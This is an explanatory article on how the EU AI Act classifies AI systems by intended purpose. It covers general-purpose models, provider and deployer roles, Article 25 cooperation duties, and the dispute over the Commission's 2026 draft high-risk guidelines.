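# Classifying AI systems by intended purpose when the underlying models are general

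## How AI systems are sorted by purpose, and who stands between a model and its user

Classification by intended purpose regulates artificial intelligence by basing a supplier's legal duties on the use it intends for its product. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has heavy duties for that product but almost none for software it sells for sorting holiday photographs, even if both run on the same underlying technology. The best-known law of this type is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Legislators revised it with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (the 2026 amendment), which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

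Classifying AI systems by intended purpose suits products whose makers decide what they are for before building them. But much AI software is now made by adding an interface and some instructions to a general-purpose model, meaning a trained model that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. One company supplies the model, another decides what the product is for, and a third often stores or sells it. How far a stated purpose can divide responsibility among these companies is contested, and much of the answer depends on how the law defines its terms.

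### The four tiers

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk for AI systems, meaning working products that people can use. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, scraping photographs from the internet to build facial-recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work. The ninth, added by the 2026 amendment, covers among other things systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

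High-risk systems come next, and they carry most of the detailed duties. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product such as a lift or a toy, or a safety component of one, if older EU law already requires an outside body to check that product. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The list is worded closely around intention. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), nearly every entry opens with "AI systems intended to be used".

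Suppliers can argue that their system is exempt from the list if it poses no significant risk, for example because they intend it only for a narrow procedural task. All four grounds for this exemption also depend on the supplier's intention. The main limit on the exemption is that a system that profiles people stays high-risk, whatever its supplier intended.

Before a high-risk system can carry the CE mark, its supplier must run a risk-management process, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment. A business that uses the system must appoint competent people to oversee it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

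The third tier consists of transparency duties. Suppliers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. These duties apply in addition to the others, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants falls under both sets. For any other system, such as a spam filter or a character in a video game, the supplier need only support its own staff's understanding of AI.

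Intended purpose matters most in the high-risk tier, where classification depends almost entirely on what the supplier intends. The ban on manipulative systems, by contrast, covers those with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, and the duty to mark synthetic images depends on what a system produces.

### A separate track for general-purpose models

The Commission's original 2021 proposal took a purely risk-based approach. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated to October 2026), the Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The note says the resulting law regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

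Because capability is hard to measure, the European Commission uses training computation as a proxy. Its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with about a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes that much computation. The guidelines acknowledge that computation is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and they allow exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. Most large image generators do count as general-purpose.

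The company that makes and releases such a model has to document it for the authorities, give the developers who build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, with the trained parameters public. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes a "systemic risk". The open-source exemption then no longer applies, and the company must also test the model adversarially, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists a model's intended tasks and acceptable use policies among the things that downstream developers must receive, but this statement of purpose does not affect which duties the company owes.

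### What already applies

The law takes effect in stages. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the 2026 amendment.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules then in force |
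| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking duty for generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The amendment pushed the high-risk dates back, partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and according to the European Parliament note, they had published one of the standards by October 2026. So the part of the law that depends most on intended purpose has no enforcement record, and arguments about how well it works rest on the text, draft guidance and experience with other products. The record will build slowly even after December 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt from the new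 duties until someone significantly changes its design, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

### The terms that carry the weight

Article 3 of the Act defines AI systems and general-purpose models, and Osborne Clarke's consolidated text gives the definitions as they stand after the amendment. An AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose model is one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however its maker brings it to market.

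Little separates an AI model from an AI system. According to recital 97 of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. A text box on a web page is enough. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. In its answer to a common question, it says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that terms from early machine learning fit poorly with today's large language models, which are not obviously models *of* anything.

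A third term, "general-purpose AI system", refers to a system that runs on a general-purpose model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes". Chat assistants fit this definition, but a hiring tool built on the same model does not, because its developer has narrowed it to one job. General-purpose systems are hard to classify because they are products, and so belong in the tiers, but have no single purpose that determines which tier.

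The two most important roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops a system or a model, or has it developed, and supplies it "under its own name or trademark", whether paid or free. A company that trains a language model is the provider of that model, and a two-person firm that builds an app on it is the provider of the app. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional activity. An employer who screens applicants with a hiring tool is therefore a deployer, but a private person using an image generator at home for fun is not, and any legal limits on that person's use must come from other law, such as the criminal code.

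Intended purpose is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The definition limits the evidence to what the provider says in the instructions for use, promotional and sales material, statements, and the technical documentation. An advertisement counts as much as a disclaimer in the terms of service, so the provider cannot rely only on whichever source is most convenient.

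Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, such misuse does not in itself form part of the intended purpose. For example, if the maker of an ordinary writing assistant knows that some small firms paste CVs into it and ask who looks best, that knowledge alone would not make the assistant a hiring tool or put it in the tier for hiring tools. Once a system is high-risk, however, its provider has to estimate the dangers that arise under foreseeable misuse as well as under proper use.

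### An idea from product safety

EU legislators took the AI Act's concept of intended purpose from EU product-safety law, which has long governed products such as toys, lifts and pressure equipment. The CE mark, the conformity assessment and the phrase "placing on the market" come from the same source. Medical-device law defines intended purpose in almost identical terms. Annex I of the AI Act lists many of these older laws, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models refer to the "Blue Guide", its handbook on product rules, for their key concepts.

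Classifying by intended purpose works well for a product with one function, such as a lift. The manufacturer decides that the lift will carry people between floors, and that decision determines the load it must bear, the ways it can fail, the tests an inspector should run and the warnings on the wall. Hardly anyone buys a lift to do something else, and turning it into a different machine requires visible and expensive rebuilding. The Blue Guide treats a product as potentially new after important changes that aim to modify its "original performance, purpose or type", and it is usually clear when a lift has been changed in this way.

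Under the AI Act, too, intended purpose is the standard for almost every technical requirement on high-risk systems. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. The provider must choose training data that represent the people on whom it means the system to be used, and set testing thresholds that suit the purpose. These requirements make sense for software that ranks job applicants, because the provider can collect applications, count the errors and check whether the system treats older candidates worse. No such test exists for a model that drafts contracts, writes code and draws cartoons, because nobody can say what its error rate would measure. In its guidelines, the Commission declined to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform, saying that no precise list is feasible.

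A product built on a general-purpose model is also easier to repurpose than a lift. The lift needs new steel, whereas the product can be repurposed with a paragraph of instructions and a new name in the app store, possibly in an afternoon.

### From the model to the person using it

The chain from a model to its user usually includes four kinds of actor. The first is the model provider, the company or group that makes and releases the general-purpose model. It chooses the training data, trains and tests the model, and decides how to give others access. If the company sells access through an API (an application programming interface, which lets other firms' software send requests and get answers), every request passes through computers that the company or its cloud partner runs. The company can then filter requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. But it rarely sees the advertisement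 that drew a user in, and some contracts bar it from keeping what customers send. If the company instead releases an open-weight model, it publishes the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run. It then receives none of the requests and cannot recall the copies.

The wrapper developer builds and supplies a wrapper, a product that adds an interface, instructions or light adaptation to somebody else's model. It chooses the name, price, advertising, filters and the standing instructions under which the model answers. It deals with the users and can see what they upload. It cannot see how the model acquired its abilities, so it depends on the model provider's documents for that. Light adaptation does not make the developer a model provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, adaptation does so, as a rule of thumb, only if it uses more than a third of the computation that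 went into the original model. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission accepts that few developers currently exceed this threshold.

A host is a service that stores, runs or distributes a model or wrapper, and hosts can be quite different businesses. An app store sees the product's name, screenshots, reviews and complaints, and often handles the money. A site that offers models for download has a description and a download count for each one. A cloud company knows who rents its machines and how heavily they use them, but usually not what passes through them. Any of these hosts can cut off a product, though none of them chose its purpose or trained the model.

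The AI Act has no role called "host". It defines an "operator", a party that can owe duties under it, as a "provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor". A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available on the EU market. An app store might qualify, but the distributor's specific duties concern only high-risk systems. The Act also leaves unchanged the rules on intermediaries' liability in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Similarly, under the guidelines on general-purpose models, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider.

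The user is last in the chain and decides what to ask for. Users see only their own requests and the results, but they may know a fact that nobody else in the chain can check, such as whether the woman in a photograph agreed to how they plan to use it.

### Four cases

A rule that works for one combination of these roles can fail for another. Four cases cover most of the combinations. Two of them involve nudification apps, which make realistic nude or sexual images of real people without their consent.

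1. **A hiring tool on a rented language model.** A small firm sells employers a product that ranks job applicants, and sends each application over an API to a language model it does not own. Annex III names this use, down to systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The model company owes its duties for the model, and something further: under the revised Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it and the firm must settle in writing what information and technical access it will supply. Everyone here is open about what the product is for.

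2. **A nudification app on a rented image model.** The developer rents access to a general image model whose terms of use forbid sexual images of real people. It sells the app through an app store, where the listing may well describe an innocent photo editor. The model provider never chose this use, but the requests reach its computers, and it can end the arrangement once it notices.

3. **A nudification app on downloaded open weights.** The product, its customers and its victims are the same as before. The developer, however, has downloaded an image model and runs it on machines it rents from a cloud company. The model provider receives no requests and has no account to close. That leaves the developer, who may be anonymous or abroad, and the hosts.

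4. **A general assistant from the maker of its own model.** One company trains a model and offers it to the public, under its own name, as an assistant that writes, answers questions and makes pictures. Most people use it for ordinary things. Some try to obtain sexual images of people they know, and an employer somewhere pastes in forty CVs and asks for a ranking. There is no wrapper developer to share the blame. The company is provider of both the model and the system, owes both sets of duties, and can observe both ends. Its stated purpose is truthful and covers nearly everything.

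The supervising authority differs too. For the bans and the transparency duties, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The 2026 amendment extended the Office's exclusive competence to cases where the model and system providers belong to the same corporate group, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The AI Office therefore supervises the general assistant. National authorities would ordinarily supervise the hiring tool and both nudification apps, even where the AI Office already oversees the model inside them.

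## The case for letting the stated purpose decide

A language model that ranks job applicants can also rank restaurant reviews, with only a few lines of its instructions changed. Ranking applicants badly does more harm than ranking reviews badly, because people miss out on jobs they should have had and may never learn why. Supporters of classification by purpose therefore argue that legal duties should depend on how a system is used and fall on whoever chose that use.

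The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act came close to letting the stated purpose alone decide how a system is classified. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes the early drafts as concerned only with end uses. The Commission still presents the Act as a set of rules "regarding specific uses of AI". In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) argues in detail for keeping the focus on specific uses. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the paper's series. The views are Schnurr's own, but these companies have an obvious interest in one of his main concerns, that suppliers of general technology should not end up with duties meant for high-risk products.

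### Why duties should follow the use

Much of the harm AI does depends on the setting, and even the ban on nudification apps reflects this. Recital 12 of the European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, leaves companies free to develop the technical ability to generate and alter images. It also allows clothing try-on apps that expose nothing intimate and medical simulations that the patient has agreed to. A ban on the ability itself would have prohibited those simulations as well as the abusive apps.

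The wrapper developer also knows the setting. Teichmann argues that responsibility should grow with control over a system and should rest with those who can foresee the harm. The maker of a hiring tool knows that its customers will reject applicants based on a score. The company behind the language model knows that the model makes mistakes, but it may not know that a bakery chain is using it to choose counter staff. Schnurr points out that some suppliers cannot know how their service will be used, because an AI agent may connect to it only while the agent is running. Teichmann would still give the model company duties of transparency and safety for the model, because it controls the training. His argument therefore supports putting the hiring duties on the maker of the hiring tool, a narrower conclusion than some supporters of classifying by purpose would like.

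Suppose instead that every model somebody might use for hiring had to meet the hiring rules. The same model might also mark exams, assess loans and sort asylum claims, so its maker would have to satisfy most of Annex III before releasing it. Schnurr warns that high-risk duties could become "de facto general requirements" for supplying AI components, and could reach digital services that have little to do with AI. Suppliers facing vague or excessive duties might also refuse to serve high-risk customers. He thinks that would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

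Makers of open models also argue that they cannot control what happens after release. Teichmann gives this as the reason for relaxing some of their duties, since the burden moves to whoever deploys the model once anyone can download the weights. The Act applies a similar idea to finished systems. Article 2(12), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, exempts systems released under an open-source licence unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency duties. A hobbyist who publishes an open-source spam filter therefore has no duties under the Act, though one who publishes an open-source CV ranker may have many.

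A rule about use also lasts longer than a rule about technology. If the hiring firm switches to another company's model, its customers will still be choosing among job applicants, so the firm's duties will be the same.

### How Article 25 moves duties along the chain

A system's developer is normally its provider, but under Article 25(1) any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, in any of three events.

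The first is rebranding, as when a recruitment agency buys a finished CV-ranking product and sells it under the agency's name. The agency becomes the provider, although the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract.

The second is a substantial modification of a high-risk system that leaves it high-risk. The Act defines this as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the technical requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. An employer that retrains a hiring tool on its own past appointments would probably meet this test, unless the original provider had planned for such retraining. The Act makes no exception here for contrary contract terms.

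The third event matters most for general-purpose models. It occurs when somebody changes the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk, which can be a general-purpose system such as a chat assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk. A firm does this when it adds scoring instructions to a chat assistant and sells it to employers. Schnurr goes further, saying that merely deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would "likely qualify". The business using the assistant would then become its provider, even if it sold nothing.

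Paragraph 2 sets out what happens to the original provider. It stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", so the chat assistant's maker has no provider's duties for the hiring version but keeps them for the assistant it sells to everyone else. In return it must cooperate closely with the new provider. The 2024 text described this cooperation only in general terms, as necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The 2026 amendment added three specific items, to apply where relevant:

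- technical documentation good enough for the new provider to assess whether the system complies;
- information about the system's known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The European Parliament's proposed version would also have put the same duty on providers of general-purpose models that end up inside high-risk systems. Legislators left those words out of the final paragraph 2.

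The amendment kept an exemption under which the original provider need not cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. It also made this exemption more explicit. The old sentence freed the provider from having to hand over documentation, while the new one frees it from having "to cooperate with the new providers and hand over the documentation".

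The drafting is odd because the exemption cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. On a literal reading, a company that forbade high-risk use would remain the provider of the hiring version, while a company that allowed it would not. The closing words about cooperation and documentation suggest that legislators meant the exemption to remove only those duties.

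Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies something used in it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, access and assistance the provider needs to comply fully. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, so the paragraph clearly covers a company that rents out a language model.

Paragraph 4 exempts anyone who offers tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who publishes free software for extracting text from CVs therefore needs no agreement with the firms that use it. A company that publishes the weights of a general language model does need such agreements, at least on paper, though it is hard to see how it would sign them with thousands of downloaders whose names it does not know.

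Schnurr would solve this by applying paragraph 4 only where the supplier has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This would exempt a search engine that a hiring agent consults. It would probably also exempt most makers of open-weight models, since downloading a model seldom creates a contract about a particular hiring tool. Legislators deliberately kept general-purpose models out of the open-licence exception, but under Schnurr's reading many makers of those models would get much the same exemption anyway.

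### The hiring tool, worked through

In case 1, the small firm has built its own hiring tool on a rented language model, so it is the provider from the start, and none of the three events has to occur. Paragraph 2 does not apply because no finished system passed from the model company to the firm. The written agreement in paragraph 4 connects the two companies.

From 2 December 2027, the firm has to assess the tool's risks, test it, document it and put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. The firm can do much of this alone. It could compare the tool's rankings of a few thousand old applications with those of experienced recruiters. It could also change the graduation dates on some applications and see whether the scores fall when candidates appear older.

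The agreement should require the supplier to provide what the firm cannot find out this way. Schnurr suggests that it might cover the model's intended purpose, the risks its maker has identified, the general content and quality of the training data, any tests for bias, and conditions that make the model less accurate. He also distinguishes between information that the supplier should send unasked and information that the firm should request. News of an update belongs in the first group, because a new version of the model could suddenly change the rankings even if the firm has changed nothing. Details for investigating a particular complaint belong in the second.

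Besides overseeing the tool, the employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use and tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the firm and the authorities.

Suppose a 58-year-old applicant is wrongly placed near the bottom of a list. If the firm never tested for age bias, it has failed in its duties as provider. If the instructions required a recruiter to read every application and the employer automatically rejected the bottom half, the employer is at fault. If the model company knew of the weakness and had agreed to disclose such weaknesses, it has broken the agreement. This divides the regulatory duties sensibly, because each company answers for something it could have done differently. Whether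 the applicant can get compensation is a separate matter.

The arrangement is more complicated if the firm rents the model from a cloud company and has no contract with the model's maker. Paragraph 4 refers only to agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, which suggests that the firm should approach the maker directly, if it can identify the maker. Schnurr prefers a chain in which the firm asks the cloud company and the cloud company asks the maker. That is much easier to arrange, but he concedes that Article 25(4) is "largely silent" on the obligations that companies further up the chain would have to one another.

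### The other three cases

Article 25 has no effect in case 2, the nudification app on a rented image model. Annex III does not list image-making, so the app is not a high-risk system and no duties to cooperate arise. The ban still applies, and one way to breach it is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. That covers a developer who advertises the app as a nudification tool, but one who describes it everywhere as a photo editor would escape a test based only on stated purpose. Under a pure purpose rule, the model company would have no duties for the app. Supporters would consider this right because the company's terms forbade this use, but the requests pass through the company's computers and the rule would not oblige it to look at them.

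In case 3 the developer has downloaded the model, and the allocation of duties is the same. Releasing the app under an open licence would not help the developer, because the open-source exemption does not cover banned systems. The maker of the open-weight model has no duties for the app and, on the control argument, should have none. But the whole duty then rests on a developer who may be anonymous or abroad. Supporters can fairly reply that this is an enforcement problem, which any rule aimed at the developer would share. It is still a reason to consider aiming a rule at someone else as well.

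Case 4, the general assistant, is the hardest because there is no wrapper developer to choose a narrower use. The company does not intend its assistant to make sexual images of real people, so it would pass a test based on intention alone. The people who ask for such images at home are not deployers, so they have no obligations under the Act. A rule based only on purpose would therefore leave nobody responsible under the Act for the images. Legislators did not accept that result, and the ban can also apply on the basis of foreseeable results and missing safeguards.

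On Schnurr's reading of the third event, an employer who pastes forty CVs into a general-purpose AI system and asks for a ranking has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with a conformity assessment to carry out. It is not certain that such brief use changes the system's intended purpose, since the Act defines that purpose by what the provider says and the employer has said nothing. If it does, the duty falls on whoever chose the use, as the theory requires, but in this case that is an HR manager who has almost certainly never heard of Article 25.

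### Can a supplier leave with one sentence?

Critics of the exemption in paragraph 2 say a large company can add a line to its terms forbidding high-risk use, take the subscription money, and leave its customers to comply without help.

One reply is that the exemption is narrower than it looks, because it applies to companies that supply AI systems and paragraph 4, which covers models, has no equivalent. The model company in case 1 therefore cannot use it to avoid the written agreement, and no similar exemption removes the company's separate duties for the model itself. The preamble also treats cooperation as the default. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 85* calls on providers of general-purpose systems to cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation".

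Schnurr would let suppliers under paragraph 4 opt out too, because he thinks they should be free to decline high-risk business. But he would disregard a supplier's declaration if it already has a contract concerning the high-risk system and its marketing or other circumstances show that it knew of the use and accepted it. This is a good test, and it would catch a company that forbids hiring uses in its terms while its sales staff pursue recruiters as customers. But it is only a recommendation, and paragraph 2 contains nothing like it. In the meantime, the definition of intended purpose offers some protection because sales material counts as evidence. A company that advertises its assistant for hiring therefore risks being the provider of a high-risk system in its own right.

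The exemption seems to cover a company that prohibits hiring uses in its terms, never advertises them and avoids finding out what its customers do. Supporters can say that a developer who builds a hiring tool on such a system has ignored a clear warning and should have chosen another supplier. That argument is persuasive for a software firm comparing suppliers, provided that some of them still accept high-risk work. It is much less persuasive for the HR manager in case 4, who needs the documentation most and is least likely to have read the terms.

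### Can a small developer test what it did not build?

The other common objection is that the duties fall on the company least able to carry them out. A two-person firm cannot inspect a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and it did not choose the training data.

The firm can, however, test its own product. Schnurr accepts that "in principle" a developer can measure the performance of the finished system independently. For a hiring tool, that measurement matters most, because a bad ranking harms an applicant whatever happened inside the model. The model company could not run this test properly, because it has neither the firm's instructions nor the job applications the firm's customers receive.

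Testing from outside, though, can show that scores fall for some group but not why, and it can miss weaknesses nobody thought to look for. The firm must also retain the logs it controls, but Schnurr notes that a developer using an API typically cannot access logs generated on the model company's side. He reports that several observers have concluded that developers in complicated supply chains cannot fully comply on their own.

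The firm therefore has to rely on Article 25 to obtain the missing knowledge, and it may not obtain enough. Under Schnurr's account of paragraph 4, the firm can ask only for information that is necessary for a specific duty and within the state of the art. Suppliers may also withhold trade secrets. Schnurr suggests giving the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, but says the paragraph currently contains no separate legal basis for either arrangement. A small firm negotiating with one of the largest AI companies will also probably lack the bargaining power to change the standard agreement it receives.

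The 2026 amendment also reduces the work for small companies. They can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and all small and medium-sized businesses can now use a simplified quality-management option once reserved for the very smallest. Neither change gives them any information about the model. The case for classifying by purpose survives the objection, since somebody has to test the hiring tool as a hiring tool and the firm is best placed to do it. But the case depends on how much information model companies actually share.

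### The planned guidelines

Commission guidance could settle several of these points. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported in December 2025 that the AI Office would write guidelines during 2026 on value-chain responsibilities, the subject of Article 25. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists a separate document on substantial modification.

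Some of the other planned documents have reached the draft stage. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that the draft on high-risk classification came out on 19 May, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments on another. In June 2026, Schnurr was still asking for Article 25 guidance on which requests a supplier may refuse and how far the duties should pass up the chain. He wrote that developers were already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk rules.

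## The case for presuming that a general system covers high-risk uses

If classification depends only on what a supplier says its product is for, the supplier of a general assistant can stay out of the high-risk tier by never mentioning hiring, credit or exams. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would prevent this by treating a supplier as intending the high-risk uses too if it presents its system as useful for almost anything, without consistent limits.

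The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. They would still matter, because providers classify their own systems and the national authorities that check them are meant to use the same guidance. The Commission extended its consultation from 23 June, the deadline Wilson Sonsini gave, to 23 July. When it closed, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported business groups' fears that the draft would bring general-purpose AI into the high-risk category. In September the text was still a draft, and software companies were lobbying to have it rewritten. It seems not to have been adopted since, so the arguments below concern the May wording.

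### What paragraph 12 requires

Most of the dispute is about paragraph 12, which covers systems with several purposes and general-purpose systems such as chat assistants. Under this paragraph, classification depends on how the provider presents the system in its instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation. If the provider presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", and neither limits it consistently nor excludes high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. The Commission adds that this applies "in particular" where the system's capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

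A provider must state limits on use clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service is therefore not enough if the provider's examples or general marketing promote the excluded use. For example, the exclusion fails if an assistant's terms forbid using it to select staff but its website offers sample prompts for recruiters.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption and thinks it may set a high bar. It notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly market their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. A provider can rebut the presumption only through its own materials, so evidence that hardly any customers use its system for hiring would not help.

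Two days after the passage was published, Smith (2026) wrote in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that it changes what some people had assumed about general assistants. They had presumably expected an assistant to stay outside the high-risk tier until somebody gave it a high-risk purpose.

### Foreseeable use and foreseeable misuse

Paragraph 10 of the same draft repeats the Act's rule that reasonably foreseeable misuse lies outside the intended purpose. Two paragraphs later, the Commission treats reasonably foreseeable uses as a sign of what the provider intends. In its response to the consultation, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK, 2026) objects that this makes the two concepts hard to tell apart.

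They are compatible if misuse means departing from a use that the provider has described. Ranking applicants with an ordinary writing assistant is such a departure, even if it is predictable. But if the assistant is sold for "any task at work", an employer who ranks applicants with it is using it as advertised. Foreseeability then only helps to show which uses the provider's broad description covers.

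The draft does not keep strictly to this reading. An authority could take the words "in particular" to mean that ability and predictability are sufficient whenever a description is a little loose. But elsewhere the Commission ties classification to the provider's definition. Paragraph 77 equates "intended to be used" with the purpose the provider defines, and paragraph 70 calls that purpose "the only relevant determinant". The narrower reading of paragraph 12 fits these passages better.

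DIHK asks for sample wording, worked examples and a checklist of the minimum information that defines a purpose. It also points out that if the original purpose is uncertain, it is hard to tell whether a later change counts as a substantial modification. This could affect the exemption for systems already on the market.

### Why silence should not be an escape

Without some presumption, a provider can avoid the high-risk duties by describing its product vaguely. The small firm in case 1 says it sells a hiring tool, so it owes all of those duties. A competitor could use the same model to rank the same applications but owe none of the duties, because it sells recruiters an assistant "for everything your business does". Applicants would be exposed to the same errors with either product. The presumption removes the advantage of being vague, and it fits the Act's definition of intended purpose,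 because a provider that claims its product does everything has in effect claimed that it does hiring.

Supporters also argue that providers can limit their systems when they want to. Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, defends paragraph 12 on this ground in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. In Dantas's example, ChatGPT learned enough from the internet to explain bomb-making, but OpenAI trained it to refuse. Dantas argues that companies that have done this cannot claim to be unable to constrain their models. They can meet the high-risk rules for the parts of the system that need it or for the whole system, or they can build a version that excludes high-risk uses.

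The bomb example proves less than Dantas suggests, because requests for bomb-making instructions are fairly distinctive. A request to rank forty CVs looks much like a request to improve one CV or to rank forty competition entries, so a filter would miss some hiring requests and block some harmless ones. Still, the example rebuts a company's claim that it can do nothing.

Paragraph 12 might not require a filter. It tests whether the provider's materials limit the use, and its last sentence requires limits that the provider has "described across all materials". Dantas reads the paragraph as requiring providers to actually restrict the excluded uses, while the paragraph's leading critics read it as requiring them to prevent every such use. Both readings add a technical requirement to a paragraph about what providers write.

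### The objection that every assistant becomes high-risk

Those critics include the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. Its July response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argued that paragraph 12 and two others "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". Its September paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems...* (2026), said the draft turns the intended-purpose test into "a capability test".

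The objection is strongest when it concerns compliance. An assistant whose provider excludes no uses would fall under the rules for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and asylum claims. The provider would need suitable data, error rates and instructions for each use. Probably no provider could do this for a general-purpose assistant, so in practice every provider would have to exclude most of Annex III.

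The Act's wording also supports the critics. Article 25 covers customers who turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, so legislators must have expected some of these systems to start outside the high-risk tier. If capability alone made a finished assistant high-risk, the separate rules for general-purpose models would lose much of their point. BSA adds that a change this large should not come through guidance, which is a fair point because guidelines can interpret the Act but cannot amend it.

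These arguments would defeat a rule that classified every capable system as high-risk, but they are weaker against a rule that excludes any system with clear and consistent limits. Under that rule, some general-purpose systems would still fall outside the high-risk tier, and Article 25 would still apply to customers who ignored the limits. The model track would also still cover something separate, because a company that only offers a model through an API supplies no finished assistant to classify. Dantas wants both tracks to apply in parallel, one based on a system's use and the other, through the systemic-risk tier, on its model's capability.

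BSA has proposed two remedies. In September it asked the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. That would remove the worst ambiguity and leave the presumption standing, because the presumption rests mainly on the sentence before it. In July BSA had gone further and asked that a system stay out of the high-risk tier if it is presented as general and as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. This would abolish the presumption. Hardly any general assistant is designed specifically for hiring, so its provider could truthfully say that it isn't and still advertise it for everything. BSA's request for examples of adequate limits is much easier to accept.

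Smaller developers have different interests. ACT (2026), in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines*, represents small businesses that make apps, many of which are wrappers on someone else's model. It asks the Commission to confirm that a wrapper with a clear, narrow purpose does not become high-risk just because the underlying model could do more, but it does not ask for any deletions from paragraph 12. The draft already suggests that reading, since it classifies systems by their purpose, but an example would help small firms without lawyers.

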